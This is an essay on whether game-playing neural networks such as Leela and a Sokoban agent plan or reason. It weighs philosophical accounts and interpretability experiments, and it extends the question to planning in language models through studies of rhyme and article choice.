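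### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, Ned Block used a famous thought experiment to argue that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. As Grzankowski (2024) describes it in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, a conversation of limited length has only finitely many sensible versions, so someone could in principle list them all and store the list in a machine. The machine would look up what the other person has said so far and give the next line. It could talk as well as any of us, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own.

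Chess players already use something like this for positions with few pieces. An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with up to seven pieces, so a program that consults it can play those positions perfectly without looking ahead. The look-ahead took place earlier, when another program filled in the table by working backwards from the final positions. One might suspect the same of Leela, because the targets it learned from were also the results of a search.

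However, Leela cannot be a complete look-up table. Chess has more than 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions and Leela has about 10<sup>8</sup> parameters, so it must use the same method for many positions. This answers only the literal version of Block's worry, because a method can cover many cases and still be unintelligent.

Grzankowski gives the example of a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The small language model GPT-2 correctly supplies "Mary" as the next word. Researchers found that the model in effect collects the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. A person would get the answer from knowing who is giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves. Grzankowski considers GPT-2's method much closer to mechanical pattern matching than to thinking. He first says what process would amount to competence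 at a task, then looks inside the system for that process. Applied to the knight puzzle, his test depends largely on the dispute between p.b. and Jenner. The network would pass if it follows the line to checkmate, as a competent player does, but not if it gets the same answer with less computation by going through a list of conditions on h4 and h6.

Some critics reply to Block that our intuitions about his machine don't matter because it could never exist, and that any real machine that talked or played that well would need a more interesting method. They may be right, and if so, good behaviour is decent evidence of a good method. But Block needed only to show that different processes can produce the same behaviour and that the difference matters to us. His example doesn't show which processes are good enough.

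### Can Leela be wrong about a future move?

In 1988, Fred Dretske proposed a theory of when a process depends on what something means. Grzankowski introduces the difficulty with Dretske's example of a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word that means "love". The glass would have shattered whatever the word meant, so the meaning doesn't help explain why it broke. Meaning might seem just as irrelevant inside a computer, where one number leads to another.

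Dretske's solution is to look at how the connection came about. Suppose an internal state of an animal reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. At first the state has no effect, but then the animal learns to reach upwards whenever the state occurs, because this gets it fruit. The state now causes reaching because it indicated fruit. Dretske says the state represents fruit only from that point. The metal strip in a thermostat also turns on the boiler because its shape indicates the temperature, but an engineer made that connection. Grzankowski thinks a system that learns such connections could have meanings of its own, and he finds a promising case in a network trained on the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers edited this record, its moves changed to match the edited board.

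Leela's activations on h4 fit this account quite well. They carry information about the third move, and training presumably built the connection from h4 to g6 because using this information led to better predictions. If so, there is a thin sense in which Leela favours the knight move because the rook move supports it, since training kept the connection because third moves of this kind do support such first moves. Leela itself need not take the rook move to support the knight move. If this is enough for reasoning, many simpler responses count too, such as a frog shooting out its tongue at small dark objects, which it does because such objects were usually food during its evolution.

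The activations can indicate a present fact about the position, but not the future rook move itself, which hasn't happened and may never happen. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about what determines a representation's content. One way to compare the possible contents is to ask when each would be false. For example, we could ask which would be false if the activations on h4 stayed the same when a piece on h6 blocked the rook's check.

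| Possible meaning of the activations on h4 | Is it true when a piece on h6 blocks the check? |
|---|---|
| A rook can go to h4 | Yes |
| A rook will go to h4 in this game | Depends on how the game continues |
| Rook to h4 is the best third move | Probably not |
| Rook to h4 gives checkmate | No |

Dretske's theory, like the conditions that Geiger and colleagues adopt, requires that a representation can be wrong. In the knight puzzle, the clearest evidence of an error would be for Leela to store "rook to h4" when the attack fails, and to sacrifice the knight because of it. The existing experiments don't show this. Jenner and colleagues chose altered boards on which Leela had mostly stopped favouring the sacrifice. In Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, the right future move could usually still be decoded, and the mistake was in how Leela used it. Patching does put false information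 on h4, and Leela then becomes less likely to choose a knight move that still works, but almost any damage to the right place could make that move less likely.

The Sokoban agent provides a better case. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. The change acted like false information that the square was open, and the plan would have been right if it had been. The arrows, however, are more like instructions than descriptions. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory develops ideas like Dretske's, distinguishes representations that describe how things are from those that direct what to do. If an inserted arrow means "push the box right", it cannot be false, although the network can fail to carry it out.

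Shea also ties content to a system's task, which is what evolution or learning has shaped it to do. A state represents the fact that explains how the state helps the system do that task. The Sokoban agent's task is to get boxes onto targets. Leela's is less obvious. Training shaped it to predict which moves a search would visit most, so the activations on h4 might represent where the search would go rather than where the rook should go. The two nearly always coincide, so finding out which one the activations represent would require positions in which the search is reliably wrong.

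An old objection to theories of this kind is that they make meaning depend on history. If a random number generator happened to produce Leela's exact parameters, the copy would play the same chess, but its activations would not have gained a function through learning, so on Dretske's theory they would represent nothing. His defenders accept this and say that the copy's success would be pure coincidence, which the meaning of its states could not explain. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) illustrates why history might matter with the example of a bank's neural network that gives a customer a credit score of 550. With different training data, the same initial network could have become a program for judging people's politics, so its design alone doesn't explain why its output is about credit.

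### A log of Leela's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research goal that would apply several of these ideas. He wants systems that log another AI system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. In his simplest example, from chess, the log records the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, held with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A fuller log would also record reasons by linking entries to the later ones they helped produce.

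Chalmers decides what belongs in the log using two principles that most theories of mental content share in some form. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, and the second is that it represents whatever explains how the system uses it. Probes provide evidence of what information a state carries, and interventions provide evidence of how the system uses it.

If we try to write Leela's log for the knight puzzle, the last entry, the knight move, is easy. Probes and patching both give good support for an entry for the rook move, and patching also justifies a link from it to the knight move. The judgement that the knight move will win has much less support. In p.b.'s test, the value output was often only mildly favourable even when Leela chose the first move of a forced mate. As for the goal of winning, Chalmers notes that probes suit belief-like states and that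 it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.

The forgotten puzzles show that we cannot just fill in the missing entries in Leela's log with what a human player would think. Chalmers suggests that having beliefs and desires partly consists in acting in ways you believe will get you what you want. If the log contained both the goal of winning and the judgement that a certain sacrifice wins, Leela should play the sacrifice, but in these puzzles it plays something else. So either Leela doesn't have winning as its overriding goal, or it never quite judges that the sacrifice wins. Sandmann and colleagues' results suggest that both may be true.

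Chalmers defines generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, so his approach avoids the objection that a network has no mind and therefore no beliefs to log. By this standard, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Attributing these attitudes is justified because it helps us explain and predict behaviour. He treats whether an AI system also has genuine mental states as a separate question, and a partly verbal one, because he thinks there are several notions close to belief and no deep fact about which of them is really belief. Researchers can therefore use his approach to say a lot about Leela without deciding whether it has cognition, as long as nobody later treats the generalised attitudes as proof of a mind.

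### The same answer by the same route

Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1980 that a computer model that gives the same answers as people explains their thinking only if it also uses the same algorithm. One way to compare algorithms is to see how the time they take depends on the problem. If people take longer for every extra move in a line of play, a correct model should take more steps too.

Leela fails this test as a model of a person's considered choice because it always does the same amount of computation, though it might pass as a model of a first impression. The Sokoban agent needs more time for longer routes, which is the right sort of evidence, but researchers would have to compare its times with people's on the same levels. For chess, such comparisons first require a process-level theory of how people choose their moves.

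Pylyshyn's standard is too strict as a condition for having cognition at all. Martians who solved problems by methods unknown on Earth would fail it, but it would be odd to conclude that they could not think. Chalmers makes a similar point about belief. If having beliefs depended on the details of human psychology, Martians who seemed to have beliefs might turn out to have none, and he does not think we use the word "belief" so narrowly. Pylyshyn's standard is right for the narrower claim that Leela's look-ahead shows how people look ahead.

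### The man in the chess room

John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for having a mind. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him Chinese writing, and by following the rules he passes back sensible replies in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle later described a version with chess. The man receives symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions, and he looks up which symbols to send back. He may play excellent chess without knowing that he is playing.

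If the man in Searle's Chinese room did all of Leela's arithmetic by hand, he would write down the numbers for the square h4 in layer 10. A probe could decode the rook's move from them, but he would still know nothing about rooks. So for Searle, look-ahead makes no difference to whether the system understands chess. It is a more elaborate calculation, and any meaning it has exists only for the people who interpret it.

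The best-known reply is that the whole system, including the rules and the notes, might understand chess even if the man, who is only one part of it, doesn't. Searle answered that if the man memorised everything and did the work in his head, there would be no larger system, and he still wouldn't understand chess. This assumes that the man must understand whatever happens in his head, which someone who accepts the reply will deny. On Dretske's theory, it also matters how the rules came about, and the thought experiment leaves this out. If they came from learning in which certain symbols acquired a use because of what they indicated, those symbols may have a meaning that the man doesn't know.

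Searle thought that brains produce minds through their biological powers, and that a machine with equivalent powers could also have a mind. But his argument implies that nothing researchers discover about Leela's computation could show that Leela thinks.

### Where the accounts leave the two networks

The table below gives the verdict under each account, based on the evidence so far. "Choice of account" in the last column means that people who favour different accounts would still disagree even if all the experiments succeeded.

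| Account and what it would establish | Leela | Sokoban agent | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian: reasoning for which the thinker is responsible | No | No | Choice of account |
| Broome: reasoning as following a rule, open to correction | No, since it cannot check its answer | Not shown, though it revises its routes | Missing evidence, and some doubt about what would count as evidence |
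| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum: inference by logical rules | Not shown | Not shown | Missing evidence of sentence-like structure |
| Bratman: planning as commitment | No, since it starts afresh at each move | Partly, since its plans persist and guide later moves | Missing evidence that its plans resist small temptations to change |
| Dennett: beliefs and desires | Yes, with some poor predictions | Yes | Choice of account |
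| Block: a process better than looking up answers | Not a complete look-up table, but perhaps a list of patterns | Yes | Missing evidence about how Leela arrives at the future move |
| Dretske and Shea: representation of future moves | Probably, but of what exactly is unclear | Yes | Missing evidence of an error that leads Leela to the matching wrong move |
| Chalmers: generalised attitudes, with no mind required | Yes for some belief-like states, unclear for goals | Yes, with better evidence of a goal | Missing evidence about goals, then choice of account on whether any of this is mental |
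| Pylyshyn: a model of human thinking | No for considered moves | Unknown | Missing evidence about people |
| Searle: a mind in virtue of computation | No | No | Choice of account |

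## Does the word "cognitive" claim too much?

Philosophers may never agree on what reasoning and cognition are, but researchers have to describe what they find, and the words they choose affect what readers expect a network to do. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-sounding terms have become more common in research on language models. The two main papers on Leela show how much the wording can vary even when researchers use much the same methods on the same network and get compatible results.

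### Two descriptions of one network

Jenner and colleagues mostly use the term "look-ahead", do not claim to have found search, and put quotation marks around "backward in time". Their introduction is a little looser and describes chess as a good place to find out whether networks learn "reasoning algorithms". Jenner was looser still in his exchange with p.b., where he wrote of "a particular structure in Leela's cognition". He was explaining why he avoids absolute claims about how much of Leela's play is reasoning, so by "cognition" he probably meant whatever goes on inside the network.

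Cruz uses stronger words. His abstract refers to "cognitive-like processes", and his introduction to "internal reasoning processes", "sophisticated planning behavior" and "advanced cognitive processes". He reports his results mainly in terms of squares, attention heads and log odds, though he also says that the model "considers" moves. His experiments went further than the earlier ones, which could justify saying that Leela looks further ahead than Jenner and colleagues had shown, or that it compares two lines. But he did no additional experiment to justify calling this "cognitive".

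He is also inconsistent about "pattern matching". He takes the behaviour of head L12H12 at different distances into the future as a sign that Leela has learned "general pattern-matching mechanisms". He then concedes that pattern matching might explain everything he found, but a few sentences later, in the conclusion, he writes that his work challenges the view of networks as "merely statistical pattern matchers".

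### Call it G0034

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He wrote that a programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding.

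*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives one of McDermott's examples. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If we rename the second term, we get IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which is much less impressive. If we rename the other terms too, nobody can tell what the program is about.

Training produced the parts of Leela, so nobody named them in advance, but researchers name the parts they find and can still choose names that claim too much. "L12H12" is harmless because it only gives the head's location. "Look-ahead" is also a fairly safe name. If Jenner and colleagues had called their finding G1, Leela's choice of first move would still depend on what it stores on the square where the third move lands, and the puzzle's solution would still determine which square that is. Lin and colleagues' "reasoning pathway" is harder to justify.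 It is a graph of the features that most affect a move's probability, and if it were called G2, nothing about it would suggest reasoning. Another name, the "fork detector" in the chess network Maia-3, has already turned out to be wrong.

The arrows in the Sokoban agent pass the test best. If Bush and colleagues had called them A, B, C and D, someone else could have worked out which was which by inserting them and watching where the boxes went. (This would have taken patience, because on difficult levels the boxes often ignore an inserted arrow.)

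McDermott called misleading names "wishful mnemonics", and Mitchell finds them throughout modern AI. For example, she quotes David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, as saying that AlphaGo "thought it would win" one match only towards the end. Silver knows how AlphaGo works, so his remark may be shorthand, but Mitchell argues that shorthand can still mislead the public and journalists, and can unconsciously affect how experts think about their own systems.

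She also objects to "learning". She argues that if a machine had learned something in the human sense, we would expect it to be able to use that knowledge in other contexts, and in 2021 machines often could not. Her objection is therefore partly about evidence, because people can test whether a machine does what the word leads them to expect.

### Telling a watch to do better next time

People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, explains that this is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. He worries more about systems that behave so much like humans that people do draw further conclusions. He does not argue that an AI system could never deserve words such as "believes". When he asks whether a system "really" believes something, he is asking whether we would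 still want to use the word once we knew more about how the system works.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that he was writing about how to use words, not claiming that language models are nothing but predictors of the next word, as some readers had thought. He dislikes claims about what things "really" are. In his view, the word "belief" applies first of all to creatures that find things out and then change what they do. Someone asked whether a pot is full of water, for example, can go and look. The closer a system comes to behaving this way, the less careful we need to be with the word.

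On Shanahan's account, the systems furthest from it are language models on their own, which take in text and return probabilities for what comes next. Leela's network is much the same, since it does nothing until another program plays its moves. The Sokoban agent comes closer, because it acts, receives the new state of the board, and changes its route when a wall appears. But its environment is only a small grid, and he urges caution even about robots that can do only a few simple things.

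Shanahan finds "reason" harder to judge than "believe". A valid argument is valid whatever it is about, so a system could reason without any contact with the world. He points out that we can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by logical rules, because the steps that cause its output mirror the steps of a valid argument. To trust a language model's arguments in the same way, we would have to examine its internal workings and find a similar mechanism.

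Researchers have begun to examine Leela's internal workings, but their findings so far don't meet his standard. A valid argument for the knight sacrifice would have to include Black's reply, yet patching the squares of the opponent's replies has little effect on Leela's choice. A valid argument for a forced mate should also outweigh a preference for safe play, but in some of the forgotten puzzles it seems not to.

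### What would be "lower" in a network?

For more than a century, psychologists who study animals have had a rule, known as Morgan's canon, that they should not explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, the psychologist it is named after, added that the higher explanation is allowed if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process. Buckner writes in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that "lower" processes usually include reflexes, instincts and simple learning by association. Researchers try to devise a task that an animal could not solve with these alone.

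The scale in Morgan's canon ran from lower to higher in "psychological evolution and development", and a network has no place on it. Anyone who applies the canon to a network has to choose another scale. The canon seems to favour multi-move patterns over look-ahead as an explanation of Leela's play, but the choice of scale can reverse that result.

If "lower" means easier to write down, look-ahead may be the lower process. A programmer can write a basic tree search in about a page of code, whereas storing enough patterns to play chess well might take millions of parameters. In the exchange with Jenner, p.b. argued that a network that relies on patterns gets better by storing more of them, but one that had learned a general search would need less stored knowledge, so at some point in training it should begin to discard what it no longer needs. p.b. doubted that Leela had reached that stage,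 and Jenner agreed that it probably hadn't.

If "lower" means needing less computation for each move, matching patterns is lower than searching, since even a basic search has to examine very many positions. "Lower" could also mean easier to learn in training. Researchers could test this by checking whether the information about future moves appears early or late in copies of Leela saved at different stages of training.

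Psychologists mostly care about flexibility. On that scale, a pattern ranks below look-ahead because it fails when circumstances change in ways training did not cover. This version of the canon is useful because it leads to experiments. Jenner and colleagues' filter was a step towards such an experiment, but it shows only that a much weaker network's patterns were not enough to solve the puzzles. Leela can store far more patterns, and some of them may cover these puzzles.

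### An imaginary human

A strict rule against higher explanations can lead to the opposite mistake. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) argues that critics often compare neural networks with an idealised human, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Critics who show it define a mental ability by how people exercise it, then exaggerate how well people do so.

Buckner takes some of his examples from research on animals, where sceptics have compared children who took a test on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who took it with a stranger behind a plastic screen. He thinks critics of neural networks make a similar mistake when they say that networks need millions of examples and people only a few. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and its brain may replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner suggests that a fair count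 would be tens of thousands of examples.

Buckner is also suspicious of the words "real" and "genuine". Some critics have said that neural networks are incapable of "real" learning, which they think requires the ability to demonstrate what one has learned from formal definitions, as a student might prove a theorem. Buckner points out that by that standard, children do not really learn to walk. Critics can also keep raising the standard whenever a machine meets it, and they may be settling by definition a question that researchers ought to investigate. Buckner notes that even in mathematics, students who write proofs rely on perception and pattern matching more than one would expect.

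This objection also applies to Cruz's caveat. By contrasting "true planning" with "sophisticated pattern matching", he implies that a process cannot be both, but in van Opheusden and colleagues' model, people use patterns to help them plan.

Buckner states the limits of his argument. He answers four criticisms of neural networks but does not try to show that networks think as people do, and he leaves open whether they can apply what they have learned to very different tasks. So he gives no reason to excuse Leela from tests of flexibility, as long as we apply the same standard to people and remember how often people would fail.

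### Judging a word by its predictions

Mitchell and Buckner would disagree about many cases, but both treat whether a system can transfer what it has learned as a question for experiment. This suggests that a mental word is justified if the further predictions people would make from it come true. If someone cites Leela's success on hard puzzles as evidence that it plans, for example, another solved puzzle of the same kind adds very little support.

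Unlike Dennett's account, this criterion can include predictions about what happens when researchers alter a network's activations, and it tests only whether a word describes the system well.

If a system plans, we would expect at least four things of it:

- It does better with extra time, because it can work out more consequences.
- It copes with changed rules, because it works out what will happen now and does not rely on what used to work.
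- It can serve a new goal, because it can judge the same consequences differently.
- It acts on the result, so changing its plan changes what it does.

We can test these predictions on two systems whose workings we already know. Leela's full engine plans, because programmers wrote its search. A program that looks up its moves in an endgame tablebase does not plan, at least during the game.

| Prediction | Full engine | Tablebase | Leela's network alone | Sokoban agent |
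|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from extra time | Yes | No | Impossible to test directly | Yes |
| Copes with changed rules | Partly, if someone updates the rules in its search | No | Not tested; a different chess network did much worse at one variant | Copes with most new walls, but nobody has tested new rules |
| Serves a new goal | Partly, if someone changes how it scores results | No | Not tested | Not tested |
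| Acts on the result | Yes | Yes, since editing an entry can change its move | Partly shown | Yes |

The criterion separates the engine from the tablebase only if we use several predictions. If we used only the last row, the tablebase would count as a planner. The engine gets "partly" for rules and goals because its search would follow the new ones, but its network would still evaluate positions by the old ones.

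A system can also fail a prediction for a reason that has nothing to do with planning. Leela's design prevents it from using extra time, but a person who has to move within five seconds may still plan. If we changed Sokoban so that the player could also pull boxes, a person would start pulling boxes as soon as we told them. The agent would presumably carry on as before, because its filters encode only what a push does and we have no way to tell it about the change. But a planner with a false idea of the rules is still planning, so this failure would show that "plans" is true of the agent only within the game it was trained on.

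A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Akam and colleagues showed this by simulating habits that behaved like a planner. Testing more varied predictions reduces this risk, because a habit that happens to do well with extra time probably won't also work for a new goal.

People expect different things from the same word, which makes it harder to say which predictions belong to it. A chess programmer who reads that Leela "looks ahead" may expect only that it represents a later move, while someone else may imagine it picturing the board after each reply. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares "reasoning" in AI with "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that an engine contains horses. Mental words might become equally harmless once everyone knows what they don't imply. Until then, researchers can prevent some misunderstandings by stating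 which of the usual expectations they have tested.

### The Go programs that lost to a simple trick

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a neural network with a tree search and plays far better than any human. It can still miss threats that an ordinary club player would notice, so anyone who heard that it understands Go would make a wrong prediction about how it plays.

In work first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. In its most effective attack, it got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated these stones as safe until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned the attack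 and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

In 2024, several of the same researchers and others tested three fixes. They examined a version of KataGo that had trained on positions of this kind, put another through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a different type of network. Some defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all of them, mostly with further variations on the ring.

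The word "plans" still fits KataGo in this example, because it does compare many lines of play before it moves. But the search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges rings, the search can compare thousands of lines and still get the wrong answer. The prediction that people would make from "understands" failed. Evidence that a system plans is therefore not enough to justify the other mental words that usually go with planning in people.

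Buckner would ask whether the comparison is fair. He defends neural networks against a similar charge, that they may confidently label pictures that look meaningless. People are good at guessing which label a network will choose, so its answer may not be as alien as it seems. That defence doesn't work for Go, where the rules determine who has won. He could more reasonably object that no human has ever faced an opponent that practised for millions of games against an unchanging copy of them, and that such an opponent might find blind spots in people too. But a person who lost this way would probably watch out for rings in the next game, whereas KataGo keeps losing the same way because it does not learn between games.

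### What does "cognitive" predict?

The psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that "everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", which he gave as the time it takes to recognise your mother. Mitchell and Buckner both object that this leaves out the fast, unconscious processes on which the rest of thinking depends. On their broader view of cognition, "cognitive-like" could fit Leela even if it only recognises patterns.

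Calling a network "cognitive" in this broad sense does not overstate what it does, but it hardly helps us predict anything about the network. The word would apply just as well to a network that reads handwritten numbers. It would also have applied to Leela before anyone looked for future moves inside it, so Cruz would not have needed his experiments to use it.

Readers who see "sophisticated cognitive processes" could reasonably expect Leela to cope with unfamiliar kinds of position and with altered rules, especially when the introduction also mentions "generalized planning strategies applicable to novel situations". Cruz suggests both as subjects for future work, so he used the phrase before anyone had tested what most readers would take it to mean. "Look-ahead" describes his results better because it leads to definite predictions about what should happen when researchers interfere with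 a future move, and some of those predictions have already come true.

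## What do game networks tell us about language models and other AI systems?

Cruz studied one chess network, but his abstract describes "cognitive-like processes" in AI systems generally. How far results like his apply to other AI systems depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

A single counterexample refutes some people's claim that trained neural networks can only match shallow patterns, because the claim covers every trained network. Jenner and colleagues use their finding in this way. They call it an existence proof of complex mechanisms in a network that nobody trained specially to have them, and add that it "certainly" allows no "immediate conclusions" about large language models.

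An existence proof depends on its example, and p.b. would say that Leela matches patterns, though very elaborate ones. The Sokoban agent is a safer example because it carried out plans that researchers had inserted. A sceptic could still say that networks only match deep patterns, but would not be denying much if a deep pattern can be a route that grows from a box to its target and changes when someone adds a wall.

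Finding look-ahead in Leela shows that a neural network can learn it, but not that any other network has. Extending the finding to another network requires an argument that the two are similar, which gets weaker the less alike they are. Jenner and colleagues make this argument about another chess network, which resembles Leela in design and strength and plays without explicit search. They conclude only that it may also have learned look-ahead or search.

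### How a language model differs from Leela

Language models differ from Leela much more than that chess network does, in at least four ways that matter here. Two make look-ahead harder to find, and the other two affect how likely it is to be there.

The chess puzzles had a known best line for the researchers to check against. Most sentences can continue in many good ways, so people who study language models choose unusual cases in which a later word, such as a rhyme, is predictable.

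Leela also has a token for every square, so the h4 token is an obvious place to look for information about a move to h4. Because a language model has tokens only for the text so far, any information about a word it will write ten words from now has to be stored on a token that stands for something else.

Leela learned from the results of a tree search, so its training targets already reflected look-ahead. A language model first learns to predict the next token in existing text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, mention a reason why this may do little to encourage planning. Suppose the text says "an accountant", but the model doesn't foresee "accountant" and predicts "a". During training, the model is then given the correct word, "an", and makes its next prediction from there. Training that makes a model continue from its own mistakes, as some kinds of reinforcement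 learning do, may encourage planning more.

Leela makes one forward pass per move and starts from scratch on the next move. A language model makes one pass per token, but later passes can use the activations from earlier tokens. This makes it more like the Sokoban agent, which carries its plan from one move to the next.

So a language model might plan less than Leela does, or more. To find out, researchers have to look inside language models.

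### Rabbit, habit and green

In 2025 a team at the AI company Anthropic looked inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it.

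The team used a separate network to break Claude's activations down into features, which are internal signals that each respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the last one also changed to fit the new ending, from "like a starving" to "a powerful".

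The team also inserted words that Claude would not otherwise have used. One poem began with moonlight, and Claude's second line without the intervention was "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the team inserted "green", Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. The team also tried the intervention on each token of the carrot poem in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

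Nobody has managed the equivalent with Leela, so in that respect the evidence for look-ahead is better in Claude than in the chess network. But the evidence in Claude is also narrower. The team found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems, and they tested the position of the intervention on a single poem. Maar, Paperno and colleagues also note in *What's the plan?* (2026) that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Claude is proprietary.

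Researchers who study language models usually call this planning, but the evidence doesn't meet all the conditions that Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban agent. Claude had two candidate words and wrote towards one of them. Nobody has shown that it predicted what each word would lead to and chose on that basis.

### Do other models do the same?

Hanna and Ameisen turned the Anthropic result into a two-part test. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word makes the model write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also makes the model write words that prepare for the later word.

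They ask for causal evidence because a probe alone is not enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from its activations, even though the task needs no planning. Forward planning alone is not enough either. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and it may fail to write "Austin" without that representation. But it would write "is" next with or without it.

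The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". The test covered five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and it had features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching such features off made the models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had chosen wrongly, multiplying the features' strength by five often corrected the error.

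A less interesting explanation is that the "accountant" feature directly favours the word "an", as "salt" might bring "pepper" to mind. To test this, the researchers strengthened the feature but froze the model's other features, so that the strengthened feature could act only directly. The effect became much weaker. The models also planned in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number that follows. Some of the smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

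In couplets, the same models planned much less. When the researchers altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Without interference, the best model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the models did not choose the earlier words in the second line to lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed that line's last word and kept the intervention on, the model produced the new rhyme no more often after the line it had written under the intervention than after its original line. These models mostly seem to retrieve the sound they need only after they detect that the line is nearly over.

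Maar and colleagues got a more positive result with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used a simpler intervention. To turn a rhyme with "wing" into a rhyme with "light", they added this to the activations on one token at the end of the first line:

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{light}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wing}}\big)$$

Each *x̄* is the average activation at that place over 85 lines that rhyme with the word. One of the models, Gemma2 9B, had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the intervention, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the models normally rhymed.

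The new ending is weak evidence of planning, because changing the activations on "wing" may simply make the model continue as if the first line had ended in "light". A model that didn't plan would then rhyme with "light" too. The words before the rhyme are better evidence, because they prepared for it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It found the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for lines written under the intervention as for ordinary ones.

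The two teams may disagree because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model already had the sound it needed and the words in between could add little. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only those words could suggest the rhyme.

Jacopin's results are the most negative. He tested four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and found that his interventions worked only right next to where the rhyme appears. When he inserted a word at the line break, where Claude's features for "rabbit" had been active, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. He then replaced all the model's activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing.

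Jacopin thinks this limits where the Anthropic finding applies but doesn't refute it. His models are far smaller than Claude, and he searched for features by the words they make a model write, which could have missed a plan stored in another form. The second limitation doesn't apply to the last experiment, which used no features. His result is compatible with Maar and colleagues' work, because they found that intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and the larger Gemma3 27B.

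*Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls a site "causally active" if swapping in the activations for another rhyme substantially redirects the output. Jacopin found no such site at the line break. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) is stricter and requires the representation of the planned word to influence every word up to it. Even Claude might fail that standard, since "the" is often the right next word however the line will end.

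### Planning piece by piece

A model that plans ahead in one task may not do so in another. The largest model Hanna and Ameisen studied planned ahead when writing "an accountant" but hardly at all when writing couplets. They think models learn to plan for some cases before others, starting with those that are common in training and easy enough for a model of that size.

The mechanisms also differ between tasks. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information from the end of the first line to the words of the second. Copying only these heads' altered activations into an ordinary run reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four examples. The two heads somewhat resemble L12H12, which links the squares of different moves in Leela. But they contribute little when the model answers questions, even though it plans there too. Intervening at the question mark changed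 both the answer and the choice between "a" and "an" before it.

Planning for rhymes is weak evidence about planning for answers even within one model, so planning in a chess network is even weaker evidence about a language model. Language models do seem likely to follow the same general pattern as game networks, learning to plan where planning reduces their errors and they have the capacity for it. Larger models planned more in both studies. In Maar and colleagues' tests, models further trained to follow instructions also planned more than the versions without that training.

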